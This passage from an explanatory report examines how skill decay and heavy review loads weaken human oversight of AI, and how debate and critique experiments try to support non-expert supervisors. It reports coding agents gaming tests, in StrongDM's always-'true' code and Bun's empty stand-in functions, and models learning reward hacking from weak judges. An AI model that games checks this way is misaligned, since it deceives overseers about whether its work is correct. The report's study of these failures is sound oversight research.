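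These results are compatible with the finding that manual control survives well. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots with different amounts of practice, while Casner's group compared different skills. A pilot can keep a skill well enough to land safely and still fly a less exact path than a colleague who practiced last week. Together, the results suggest that manual control benefits from practice and that the thinking that accompanies it may need practice even more.

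The evidence on recent practice is observational, so pilots who often fly by hand may also differ from other pilots in their aircraft, their routes or their interest in flying. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that years of service measure readiness. A manager choosing someone to take over a failed process would naturally pick the longest-serving employee, but that person may have spent the last five years approving the system's output.

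If thinking skills fade faster, a minimum number of landings is easy to count but may miss the main weakness. The nuclear rules address that weakness more directly by requiring operators to diagnose faults and by testing their knowledge. Neither regulation's text explains the choice of seven shifts or three landings, and the pilot studies do not test whether either number is enough.

Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which found that unused skills decay faster in cognitive tasks and tasks requiring accuracy than in physical ones. This is discouraging for offices, because reconciling an invoice or checking a tax difference is cognitive and requires accuracy.

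### Fewer adenomas found without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the video as the doctor works. Budzyń and co-authors (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four clinics in Poland introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after.

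The fall is 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Gan and Gan are concerned that people who rely on automation may lose the ability to check work without it. They consider the study the closest observation of this problem, because it measures what people find without an aid after they have got used to one.

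But the study measured skill only indirectly. Its percentages are the share of patients in whom a doctor found an adenoma, and nobody knows how many patients had one. If 40 percent did in both periods, the doctors would have found adenomas in 71 percent of those patients before the tool arrived and in 56 percent afterwards. But if the share of patients with an adenoma fell from 40 to about 31.5 percent, the doctors could have been as good as before.

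This is why an observational comparison can't prove that the doctors lost skill. Gan and Gan say that effort, the mix of patients and other conditions may have changed at the same time. Workload may be one of those conditions, because the clinics also carried out 734 examinations with AI in the second period, which raised the total in the study from 795 to 1,382. If the doctors had less time or were more tired, they might have missed more adenomas regardless of any effect AI had on their skill.

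Once the study's AI tool was in place, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor used it, so doctors could not reserve it for difficult patients. This makes the patients examined with and without AI during that period more comparable, but it does not make them comparable with the patients examined before the tool was introduced.

Even if the AI did cause the decline, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have looked less carefully because they had come to expect a marker on the screen. That would be closer to automation complacency than to skill erosion, and the doctors would need a reason to look harder rather than the practice and feedback that a lost skill requires.

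A better study would introduce the tool at different clinics in random order and compare clinics that have it with those still waiting. Researchers could then remove the tool for several weeks. An immediate recovery in detection would suggest that inattention had caused the decline, while a slow recovery would suggest lost skill. If the decline is real, patients examined without AI are worse off either way, so hospitals have good reason to monitor unaided detection before the cause is known.

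### Proposals for people who oversee AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, applies this kind of evidence to people who supervise AI agents. Its most direct proposal is that these supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that someone still understands the work well enough to oversee it.

The paper also proposes rotating workers, either between different tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The second kind of rotation is much more useful for keeping process knowledge. Moving a reviewer from invoices to expense claims may relieve boredom, but if software handles both, the reviewer gets no practice at either.

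Deliberate pauses either give reviewers rest, through enforced breaks and shared shifts, or make them think at the moment of decision. Reviewers might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, choose whether to see it at all, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. The agent would wait for a person to explicitly verify each consequential step before taking it.

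Organizations would also plant errors in an agent's output, and a reviewer who missed them would get a break, a different task or retraining. They could watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. They would stop rewarding reviewers for volume and would not let people review output they benefit from approving. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that breaks, rotation and planted errors do not depend on the reviewer's judgment in the moment, so they can still work when that judgment has weakened.

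*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports no experiments of its own, and the support for its proposals varies. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested some of the pauses for thought it proposes. They found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the AI when they had to commit to an answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced these errors most, a tension the later paper acknowledges. The experiment studied decision-making with AI, so it does not show whether people who work this way for years keep their skill.

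The observational studies of pilots support unaided practice. Experimental evidence also suggests that exercises can replace some routine work, since Gan and Gan cite research in which simulation with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for specific medical skills. Their proposals for rotation and breaks draw on earlier research too, but the paper offers no trial showing that these help people catch an agent's errors. The most speculative proposals are the two it presents as new, which are to track whether reviewers ask for more evidence as the stakes rise and to check whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires.

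A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which Gan and Gan also cite, is evidence against the proposal to train people to be more skeptical of AI. It found that training and instructions had not prevented automation bias, even among experts. Telling reviewers to be careful is easy, but organizations should probably rely on it least.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that managers could turn the monitoring of reviewers into workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less useful once people start working to satisfy it. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave the window open for another minute without checking anything more.

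The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorize. Aviation gives another reason to doubt the objection. Pilots had used autopilots for decades when the FAA raised its concern about manual handling errors, so familiarity with the tool had not removed the need for practice.

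### What an office could copy

Pilots and reactor operators get much of their required practice as part of the job. Pilots have to land every flight, and the law requires someone in a reactor's control room anyway. An accounts clerk who processes invoices by hand takes longer than software would, so each hour of practice reduces output.

The cost is fairly easy to estimate. If a clerk spends a share s of the time working by hand, at a speed v relative to working with the software, then total output falls by

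s × (1 − v)

Suppose a clerk handles 50 invoices an hour with the software and 10 without it, so v is 0.2. Copying the nuclear minimum of 56 hours a quarter would mean working without the software about 11 percent of the time (s = 0.11), which would reduce output by nearly 9 percent. Managers at AccComp, the accounting firm, would have found that hard to justify while nothing seemed to be going wrong.

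A clerk can also practice without delaying any payments. The software can process every invoice on time, and the clerk can work through a small sample afterwards without seeing the software's results. Comparing the two sets of answers would give the clerk feedback and might also reveal errors in the software. This would still take up the clerk's time. An experienced person, whose own judgment would also need practice, would have to decide which answer was right when the two differed.

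The lack of standardization is harder to deal with. Reactor operators have a list of faults to rehearse, such as a loss of coolant, but few accounts departments could name the equivalent faults in their own work. They could start by basing exercises on cases that have already caused trouble, such as an invoice with a missing first page, a supplier that changes its bank details or a tax rule that changes mid-year. It makes sense to write the exercises while experienced staff are still there to say what a good answer looks like. Like Bainbridge's simulators, the exercises can cover only faults that someone has thought of.

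Offices have an advantage over airlines because their software already records who handled each case and could also record whether that person had help from AI. A manager could then see how often each employee worked unaided. The Inspector General found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine this for pilots. The records wouldn't show whether the practice worked, so the office would also need something like the reactor operators' annual test.

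The greatest difficulty is keeping the practice going. A nuclear plant can't let an unqualified operator run the reactor, even when it is busy, but most offices can cancel practice sessions whenever there is a backlog. The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training but, as Gan and Gan point out, it does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work.

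A company could set its own minimum amount of practice and give someone outside the department the power to enforce it, perhaps by withdrawing an employee's authority to approve payments until their practice is up to date. Copying the minimum for pilots or reactor operators would make little sense, because nobody derived those numbers for invoices. The company would first have to decide which errors, and how many of them, its people must be able to catch without the software.

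## Software that is tested but not read by people

Some software teams no longer ask anyone to read the code that AI agents write. They judge a program only by what it does when it runs. These teams need fewer people who can read code, but someone still has to decide which behavior to test, and someone has to repair the program if the agents can't.

### What programmers know about a program

The main argument against working this way comes from Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the primary product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how a program handles some part of the world, which he called a theory. He regarded the documentation as secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is the way it is, and see how a new demand fits with what the program already does.

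His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. One group wrote it, and a second group had to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation, and personal advice from the first. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. The original programmers saw the problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it useless.

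The patches might well have worked. Naur argued that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all produce the right behavior, but only someone with the theory can tell which ones will keep the program easy to change. He called a program dead once the team with its theory had dissolved, even if it still ran and gave useful results. People notice that it is dead when they ask for a change and nobody can make it intelligently.

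Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documentation alone, and advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch. That is a strong claim to base on a few cases from his own experience and that of people he knew. He also conceded that a completely dead program would be rare, because a new team usually knows some of what the old one knew.

### StrongDM's software factory

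StrongDM makes security software that controls who can get into a company's systems. In July 2025, three people there started an AI team that would write no code by hand. McCarthy (2026), the company's technology chief and one of the three, describes the result in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. The team's two rules are that people must not write code and must not review it.

The agents made little progress until the team added tests, and then the agents took shortcuts. One was to write a program that always returns "true", which passes any test whose right answer is "true". For example, if a test checks only that a current employee can open a database, a program that lets everybody in will pass.

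The team therefore developed a different procedure:

1. People describe what the software should do, the constraints that matter and the scenarios it must handle. A scenario is a complete story about a user, such as a manager who gives a contractor access for one day.
2. Agents write the code.
3. The program runs through the scenarios using copies of outside services. StrongDM built imitations of Okta (a login service), Jira, Slack and three Google products, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour and try out failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.
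4. An AI model judges whether each run would probably satisfy the user. The share of runs that would is called "satisfaction".
5. The agents revise the code until the results are good enough, and nobody reads it.

It is less certain that the scenarios are hidden from the agents. McCarthy writes that the team "often" stores them outside the codebase, and compares them to a holdout set, the examples that developers keep out of a model's training and use to test it. The comparison implies that the agents don't see the scenarios, but he does not say so. Hiding them would also become less effective over time, because agents that revise a program after every result can fit it to the scenarios without reading them. A team would therefore need fresh scenarios for a final check.

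A high satisfaction score can also hide a serious fault. If 990 of 1,000 runs satisfy the user, the score is 99 percent, but the other ten might all be runs in which a dismissed employee can still log in. Somebody has to think of including this scenario and know that it must never fail. The copied services can also hide faults, because if Okta changes how it handles a login, the program can keep passing tests against an outdated copy.

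McCarthy gives no figures for defects, security incidents or the cost of later changes, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not how good the resulting software is. The programmer Simon Willison writes that he saw a demonstration before StrongDM published the account (Willison, 2026), but a demonstration can't show how often software fails in use. The method may not be cheap either. McCarthy says a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage has room for improvement, and $1,000 a day comes to $220,000 per engineer over 220 working days.

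Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that a team building security software has decided to treat human review as an obstacle, and that existing regulation is not ready for how this changes responsibility for software. StrongDM says that humans define the intent, scenarios and constraints, so it can still name people who are answerable. But if a customer asked why the program let an intruder in, those people would have to read unfamiliar code or ask the agents for an explanation they could not easily check.

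Naur would probably have said that StrongDM's staff have a theory of what users need but none of the program. A change that fits the program's structure and a patch that ignores it can both pass their scenarios, because both behave correctly at first. StrongDM could reply that structure no longer matters much when agents can easily rewrite everything, which is close to Naur's advice to start afresh. For that to work, the scenarios must cover everything users rely on, including things nobody thought to mention. McCarthy says that repeated changes by AI used to accumulate errors until a product collapsed, and that models available since late 2024 have reversed this. His team had worked this way for less than seven months when he published, while the compiler's decline took about ten years.

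### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

Another large project in 2026 also left most of the code to agents, but it kept much more human knowledge. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and has over 22 million downloads a month, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He had written the first version himself in Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory by hand. Mistakes in managing memory caused crashes and leaks, and Rust would have caught many of them before the program ran.

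Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to rewrite it in Rust. That might have been optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into two years or more because the old program keeps gaining features. The agents took 11 days in May 2026, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices.

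Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, working out how to translate typical pieces of Zig, and turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. In the bugs that Sumner shows, the reviewing agents saw only the proposed change, without the first agent's reasoning. Up to 64 agents ran at once. The agents then fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the program from compiling, and worked through the failing tests.

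These agents took shortcuts too. When Sumner asked them to make everything compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He noticed and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

The old program and its tests defined what Sumner's new one should do, an advantage StrongDM lacks when it builds something new. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked whichever language Bun was written in. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks, and nobody deleted or skipped any tests to make the suite pass.

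He also knew the program. He read through the translation guide, compared much of the old and new code side by side, and made sure the tests were really running. He can't have read all of a change that added over a million lines. But the new code followed the old so closely that anyone who understood one could understand the other, so Bun stayed alive in Naur's sense.

Sumner accepted the new version into the main codebase after it had passed every test on all six platforms. It still had 19 regressions, or faults in things that had worked before, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a step that tracked files for live reloading sat inside a check. Zig runs such a check in every version of the program, but Rust removes it from the version that users get, so the feature worked for developers and broke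 for some users. A person comparing the two lines could easily have thought the translation was faithful.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the AI he used, so he has an interest in the project looking good. Willison (2026) confirmed part of his account in July by examining his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and finding that it contained the Rust version. Many people were therefore already using the new Bun, although its only official release then was a test version.

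### Comparing an old payroll program with a new one

An old business program may have few tests, but its owner often has years of inputs and results. In comparison testing, a team runs the same past inputs through the old and new programs and looks for differences in the results. In parallel running, both programs process each new batch of work, and the organization relies on the old one until the new one has matched it for long enough.

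Suppose a company with 2,000 employees asks AI agents to rewrite its payroll program. The company runs last year's data through both versions, which produces 24,000 pairs of payslips. In 60 pairs, the payslips differ, and somebody has to decide which version is right. Most of the differences concern people who joined partway through a month. A worker on $3,000 a month who started on the 16th of a 30-day month has earned 15 days' pay, or $1,500. The new program leaves out the starting day and pays $1,400. The agents correct this, and the company runs both programs in parallel for three months. All 6,000 pairs match, so the company switches off the old program.

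The new program is still wrong in at least two ways:

| Payment | Correct | Old program | New program, first version | Does the comparison show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month for a new employee | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,400 | Yes |
| A week's holiday pay for a night worker | $650 | $600 | $600 | No |
| A 40-hour week under a new overtime agreement | $820 | $800 | $800 | No |

The holiday pay fault was copied from the original program, whose programmer forgot the average night bonus of $50 a week included in the employment contract. Bun's agents also copied an existing fault. The Zig code had a small counting error in its list of file names, at a point that ordinary projects apparently never reached. The translation accidentally cut the list's capacity from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, and some projects then reached the error and crashed.

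The overtime payment was correct until this year. Under a new agreement that began in January, workers get time and a half after 38 hours instead of 40, so a worker on $20 an hour should get 38 × $20 + 2 × $30 = $820 for 40 hours. Nobody told the people responsible for either program. To find this error or the missing bonus, someone who knows payroll, but not necessarily programming, has to compare payslips with the contracts and agreements themselves.

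Comparison also misses cases that never come up during the trial. If some unusual combination of circumstances occurs at random in one of every 20,000 payslips, the chance that none of the 30,000 payslips contains it is

(1 − 1/20,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

or 22 percent. Even 6,000 matches in a row are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a difference in about one payslip in 2,000, which is one a month at this company. Calendar effects are worse because they aren't random. If neither the past data nor the trial includes February 29, adding more payslips from the same months won't test it. Someone who has run payroll through a leap year might think of adding the case by hand.

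### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

Most companies that use coding agents still ask people to review at least some of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized company that makes software for other businesses. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, and compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI.

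After ten months, the company had almost reached its goal. In that time, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated checker | 19% | 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

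If these percentages start from the same period as the growth figure, then for every 100 pull requests at the beginning, 11 had no human review. By the end, those 100 had grown to 310, and about 99 had no human review, nine times as many. Reviewers commented on more pull requests, about 65 compared with 39, but could not keep up with the growth.

The company saw no obvious fall in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and did not make more urgent fixes after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop, because these measures can miss defects, outages and code that is becoming harder to maintain. They would also miss the slow decay that Naur described.

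AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human reviewer as other changes by the same developer in the same month, and reviewers took about 20 percent longer to review them. Review therefore seems to be declining more because of the volume of work than because people have decided to trust AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers similar evidence. Across 224 organizations with public AI projects, people reviewed about 80 percent of changes without detectable AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

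Review can be much rarer in open-source projects, where anyone may offer a change. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 percent of the merged changes people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Changes from people with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, which is the opposite of what would help catch mistakes by people who don't know the program.

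### Old software and retired authors

At the company He and colleagues studied, AI helped much less with old code than with new code. Developers who adopted AI produced about 44 percent more pull requests in repositories (separate collections of code) created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was about 12 percent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The company's central program dates from 2012. Newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

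Naur would have expected this result, because a change to an old program has to fit decisions that its code does not explain. Similarly, a developer interviewed in another study said that old code with many connected modules is more complex because it isn't generic.

A payroll system in COBOL, a business programming language from the 1950s, would be a harder case if the programmers who wrote it had retired. He and colleagues' company presumably still had people who knew the 2012 code. Agents could translate the COBOL program and compare its results with decades of payslips, but there might be nobody left who knew which unusual results were deliberate. An odd rule could be a mistake from 1983 or part of a union agreement that still applies. The payroll system's owner should try to settle such questions by consulting payroll staff, former employees and the contracts before switching off the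 old system, which is the best record of what the program actually did.

### Shortcuts among experienced developers

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used coding agents for their jobs at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers.

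The developers oversaw agents in four ways. They set limits in advance, for example by listing files that an agent must never delete. They planned the work with the agent and broke it into small pieces. On rare occasions, they watched the agent work. They also reviewed the results, and they talked about reviewing the most. It was hard because they had not written the code. One developer spent a long time understanding a program just to change something like a font size. Each correction could also alter other parts of the code, so they felt they had to review everything again.

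They therefore used shortcuts. Some checked an agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed code and summaries for anything odd, and they trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". Any company would count this as human review, but he could probably have caught only errors that look wrong to someone new to the language.

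Another developer held nearly the same view as StrongDM. He argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured what the designers wanted. That condition is hard to meet, and developers often ask the agents to write the tests as well. Another interviewee read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on his knowing exactly how the code worked.

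The interviews show that some experienced developers have these habits, but not how common the habits are or how many errors they let through. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents can now do much longer ones, so watching them work may matter more. Experienced users seem aware of the danger. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 of them, in which 13 were worried about subtle bugs passing review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code.

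### Learning to program with an assistant

New developers must first acquire that understanding. In Anthropic's trial, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code), and those with an AI assistant scored lower on a quiz afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives the effect size as 0.738 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average engineer with AI did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the group without it. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

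Shen and Tamkin also studied recordings of the participants' screens. Engineers who stayed engaged with the problem tended to learn, while those who delegated it to the assistant tended not to. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who delegated may have been less interested or less able to begin with.

Students show a similar gap in what they remember of their own work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 22 of 26 students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had just submitted, compared with 14 of 29 who had used it. In a later test, 12 of the 29 who had used AI could not recall any line, compared with one of the 26 who had not. Remembering a line is much less than having a theory of a program, but someone who remembers none of a program probably could not explain why it is the way it is.

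AI assistance can also improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. A company that wants its junior developers to become competent reviewers could ask them to use AI mainly for explanations. However, the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the company would need to test whether the instruction helps people who would otherwise have delegated the work.

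## Experiments in which non-experts judge work beyond their knowledge

When a company's staff can no longer judge a piece of work themselves, the company might hope that AI can help them. A manager with no legal training might use a model to help check a contract, or a new clerk might use one to help check a tax calculation. Researchers study how people can reliably supervise a system that knows more about a task than they do, a problem they call scalable oversight. They are mostly preparing for future AI systems that outperform every human, but they test their methods now with people who lack some expertise. Those people are in much the same position as a supervisor whose experts have left.

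### The basic test

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the test design that several later studies adapt. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts use the model to do the task as well as they can, without help from the experts. Once the non-experts are satisfied with the result, the experts mark it. If their method passes this test reliably, people could use it on work for which no experts exist.

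Bowman and colleagues' own experiment was simpler and used an answer key instead of experts. Participants answered exam questions and questions about a 5,000-word story they had only five minutes to look at. When they could chat with a model, they scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. But the results cover only four people per task, because the researchers excluded from each group one person who had done far better than the others without help.

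The gain may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's, rather than from good judgment. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model about it. That pattern fits this strategy, though harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations. People who use the strategy can beat the model without finding a fault in its reasoning, as long as they know the answers to some questions the model gets wrong. A supervisor who never did the work has little such knowledge.

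### A debate about a price rise

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. It relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In an invented example, a supply contract lets the supplier raise prices once a year, by no more than the rise in the consumer price index, on 60 days' written notice. On January 20 the supplier writes that prices will go up by 4 percent on March 1. The company's AI system accepts the new prices. The purchasing manager, who is not a lawyer, has two copies of a model debate whether the contract permits this:

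1. The first debater says that it does, because the index rose by 4.1 percent and the supplier has not raised prices in the past year.
2. The second quotes the notice clause and points out that March 1 is only 40 days after the letter.
3. The first replies that the supplier had already emailed a new price list on December 15, which was 76 days before March 1.
4. The second quotes that email, which calls the prices "proposed" and gives no starting date.

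The manager decides that the company doesn't have to pay the higher prices on March 1. Counting days and noticing the word "proposed" took no legal training. A single adviser arguing for the supplier might have stopped after the first point.

The debate could still mislead the manager. If the company has treated draft price lists as proper notice for ten years, a court might consider that, but neither debater would know about it unless it was in the files. The buyer who used to handle this supplier would have known. The manager's yes-or-no question also leaves out a third possibility, that the rise takes effect on March 21, when the 60 days end.

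### Stories that the judge could not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human judges and mostly human debaters. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Each question was about a science fiction story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The debaters could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software confirmed were genuine, and the judge decided when to end the debate.

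Michael and colleagues compared debate with a method called consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Judges most often erred in debates because the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in consultancies because the adviser had obscured the evidence. The researchers therefore expected better debaters to improve debate and better advisers to make consultancy worse. But they found no difference between the two methods when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers.

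Later studies gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several of them. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see the source text. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly. The purchasing manager can read the whole contract, and so is closer to the judges in the second study, although those judges were AI models.

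Prior knowledge also seems to matter. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Both skeptics and people who accepted the scientific consensus benefited, but skeptics benefited less.

### Debates between newer models

Carro and colleagues ran five versions of an experiment, recruiting 507 people online to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each claim in three short turns. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

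People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant increase, after they read a debate on the claim they were judging. Among those who consulted a single adviser, accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent. Carro and colleagues regard this as support for debate as a way for humans to oversee AI.

The result is still too weak for a company to rely on. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates in this version. The 95 percent confidence interval for their final accuracy is therefore about 47 to 68 percent, so they might have done no better than guessing. Their initial accuracy was also unusually low, and guessing alone would have moved it back toward 50 percent, so part of the gain may not be due to the debate.

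When Carro and colleagues calculated how small groups of judges would have voted, with more weight for confident members, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not help. Judges who were at least 85 percent sure after a debate were right three times out of four, but they made only 28 percent of the judgments. A company could act on confident votes and send the other cases to an outside expert, but it would then need the expert for most cases.

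### Whether the person improves on the model

For a business, simply accepting the model's answer is a more practical comparison than consultancy, because few companies would use an adviser that is wrong half the time.

Recchia and colleagues made this comparison in two experiments on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In one, 192 people each chatted with GPT-3.5 about four questions. In the other, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a newer but small model, and had over 420 participants. Its questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and detecting deception.

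| Experiment | People without AI | Model alone | People and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, chat | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | 73% | 75% | 73–74% |
| Xu and colleagues, all questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, questions on which the model was least sure | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |

In the research experiment, the 73 percent for people without AI comes from a separate group of only ten people, who searched the web but saw no AI answers. In the third row, a rule chose between the human's answer and the model's based on how confident each was, so nobody worked with the model. In the last row, people saw the model's two most likely answers.

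People did not clearly improve on the model in any of these experiments. Xu and colleagues found that people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did not help identify which questions to give to a person. Seeing the model's two best answers helped people mainly when one of those answers was correct.

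The freelancers became more confident in the model's answer after looking for evidence, even when the answer was wrong, which made some errors harder to correct. Paying some of them an extra $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, which is closely related to automation bias.

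Recchia and colleagues also had an encouraging result in the chat experiment, where half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. These participants were not significantly more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to catch. This finding was exploratory, and the equivalent group in the research experiment, who received a list of things to look up, showed no such advantage.

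A better model also makes it harder for a reviewer to help. If a is the share of the model's answers that are right, r the share of those that the reviewer leaves alone, and c the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, then their joint accuracy is

a × r + (1 − a) × c

Suppose the reviewer wrongly changes 3 percent of the right answers. If the model is right in 750 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer spoils about 23 answers and must correct at least that many of the 250 wrong ones to improve the results. If the model is right in 950 cases, the reviewer spoils about 29 and must correct at least 29 of only 50. An organization can avoid this by having reviewers flag doubtful answers instead of changing them, but then someone who knows the work has to decide each flagged case.

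### Critiques and persuasive wrong answers

A simpler method than debate is to have one model answer and another critique the answer. For the price rise, the critique might quote the notice clause and say the letter came 20 days too late. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested this on code and logic problems with AI judges. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, but only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarizing them. In the pairings where debate failed, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. The purchasing manager should therefore open the contract and count the days, even if the critique seems convincing.

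An organization without experts will struggle to verify the condition about the critic, because testing whether a critic is better than the manager requires a set of contracts with known right answers.

Critiques and debates also depend on how developers train the models, and they usually train chat models partly on human ratings of their answers. Michael and colleagues pointed out that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training will reward answers that merely sound true. Their consultancy was meant as a worst case of this problem. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan's group found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers. Since these advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time, the judges became less accurate.

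*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied models trained on ratings from a weaker AI judge. These models can learn to get high ratings without giving correct answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Training them through debate reduced reward hacking and kept the judge's performance stable, but accuracy on the mathematical tasks leveled off below what training on known answers can achieve. When the first model had given a flawed solution, it was harder for a second model to learn to convince the judge of the correct one than to learn to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots.

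Mathematics has definite answers, so results in claims handling or accounting could be better or worse. The risk for a business is clear if a vendor trains its system on the client's approvals. Approvals from experienced clerks contain some information about the quality of the work. But if their successors can't tell good work from bad, the vendor will be training the system to produce whatever they accept, and the approval rate will rise even if the work gets worse.

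### Models that make the same mistakes

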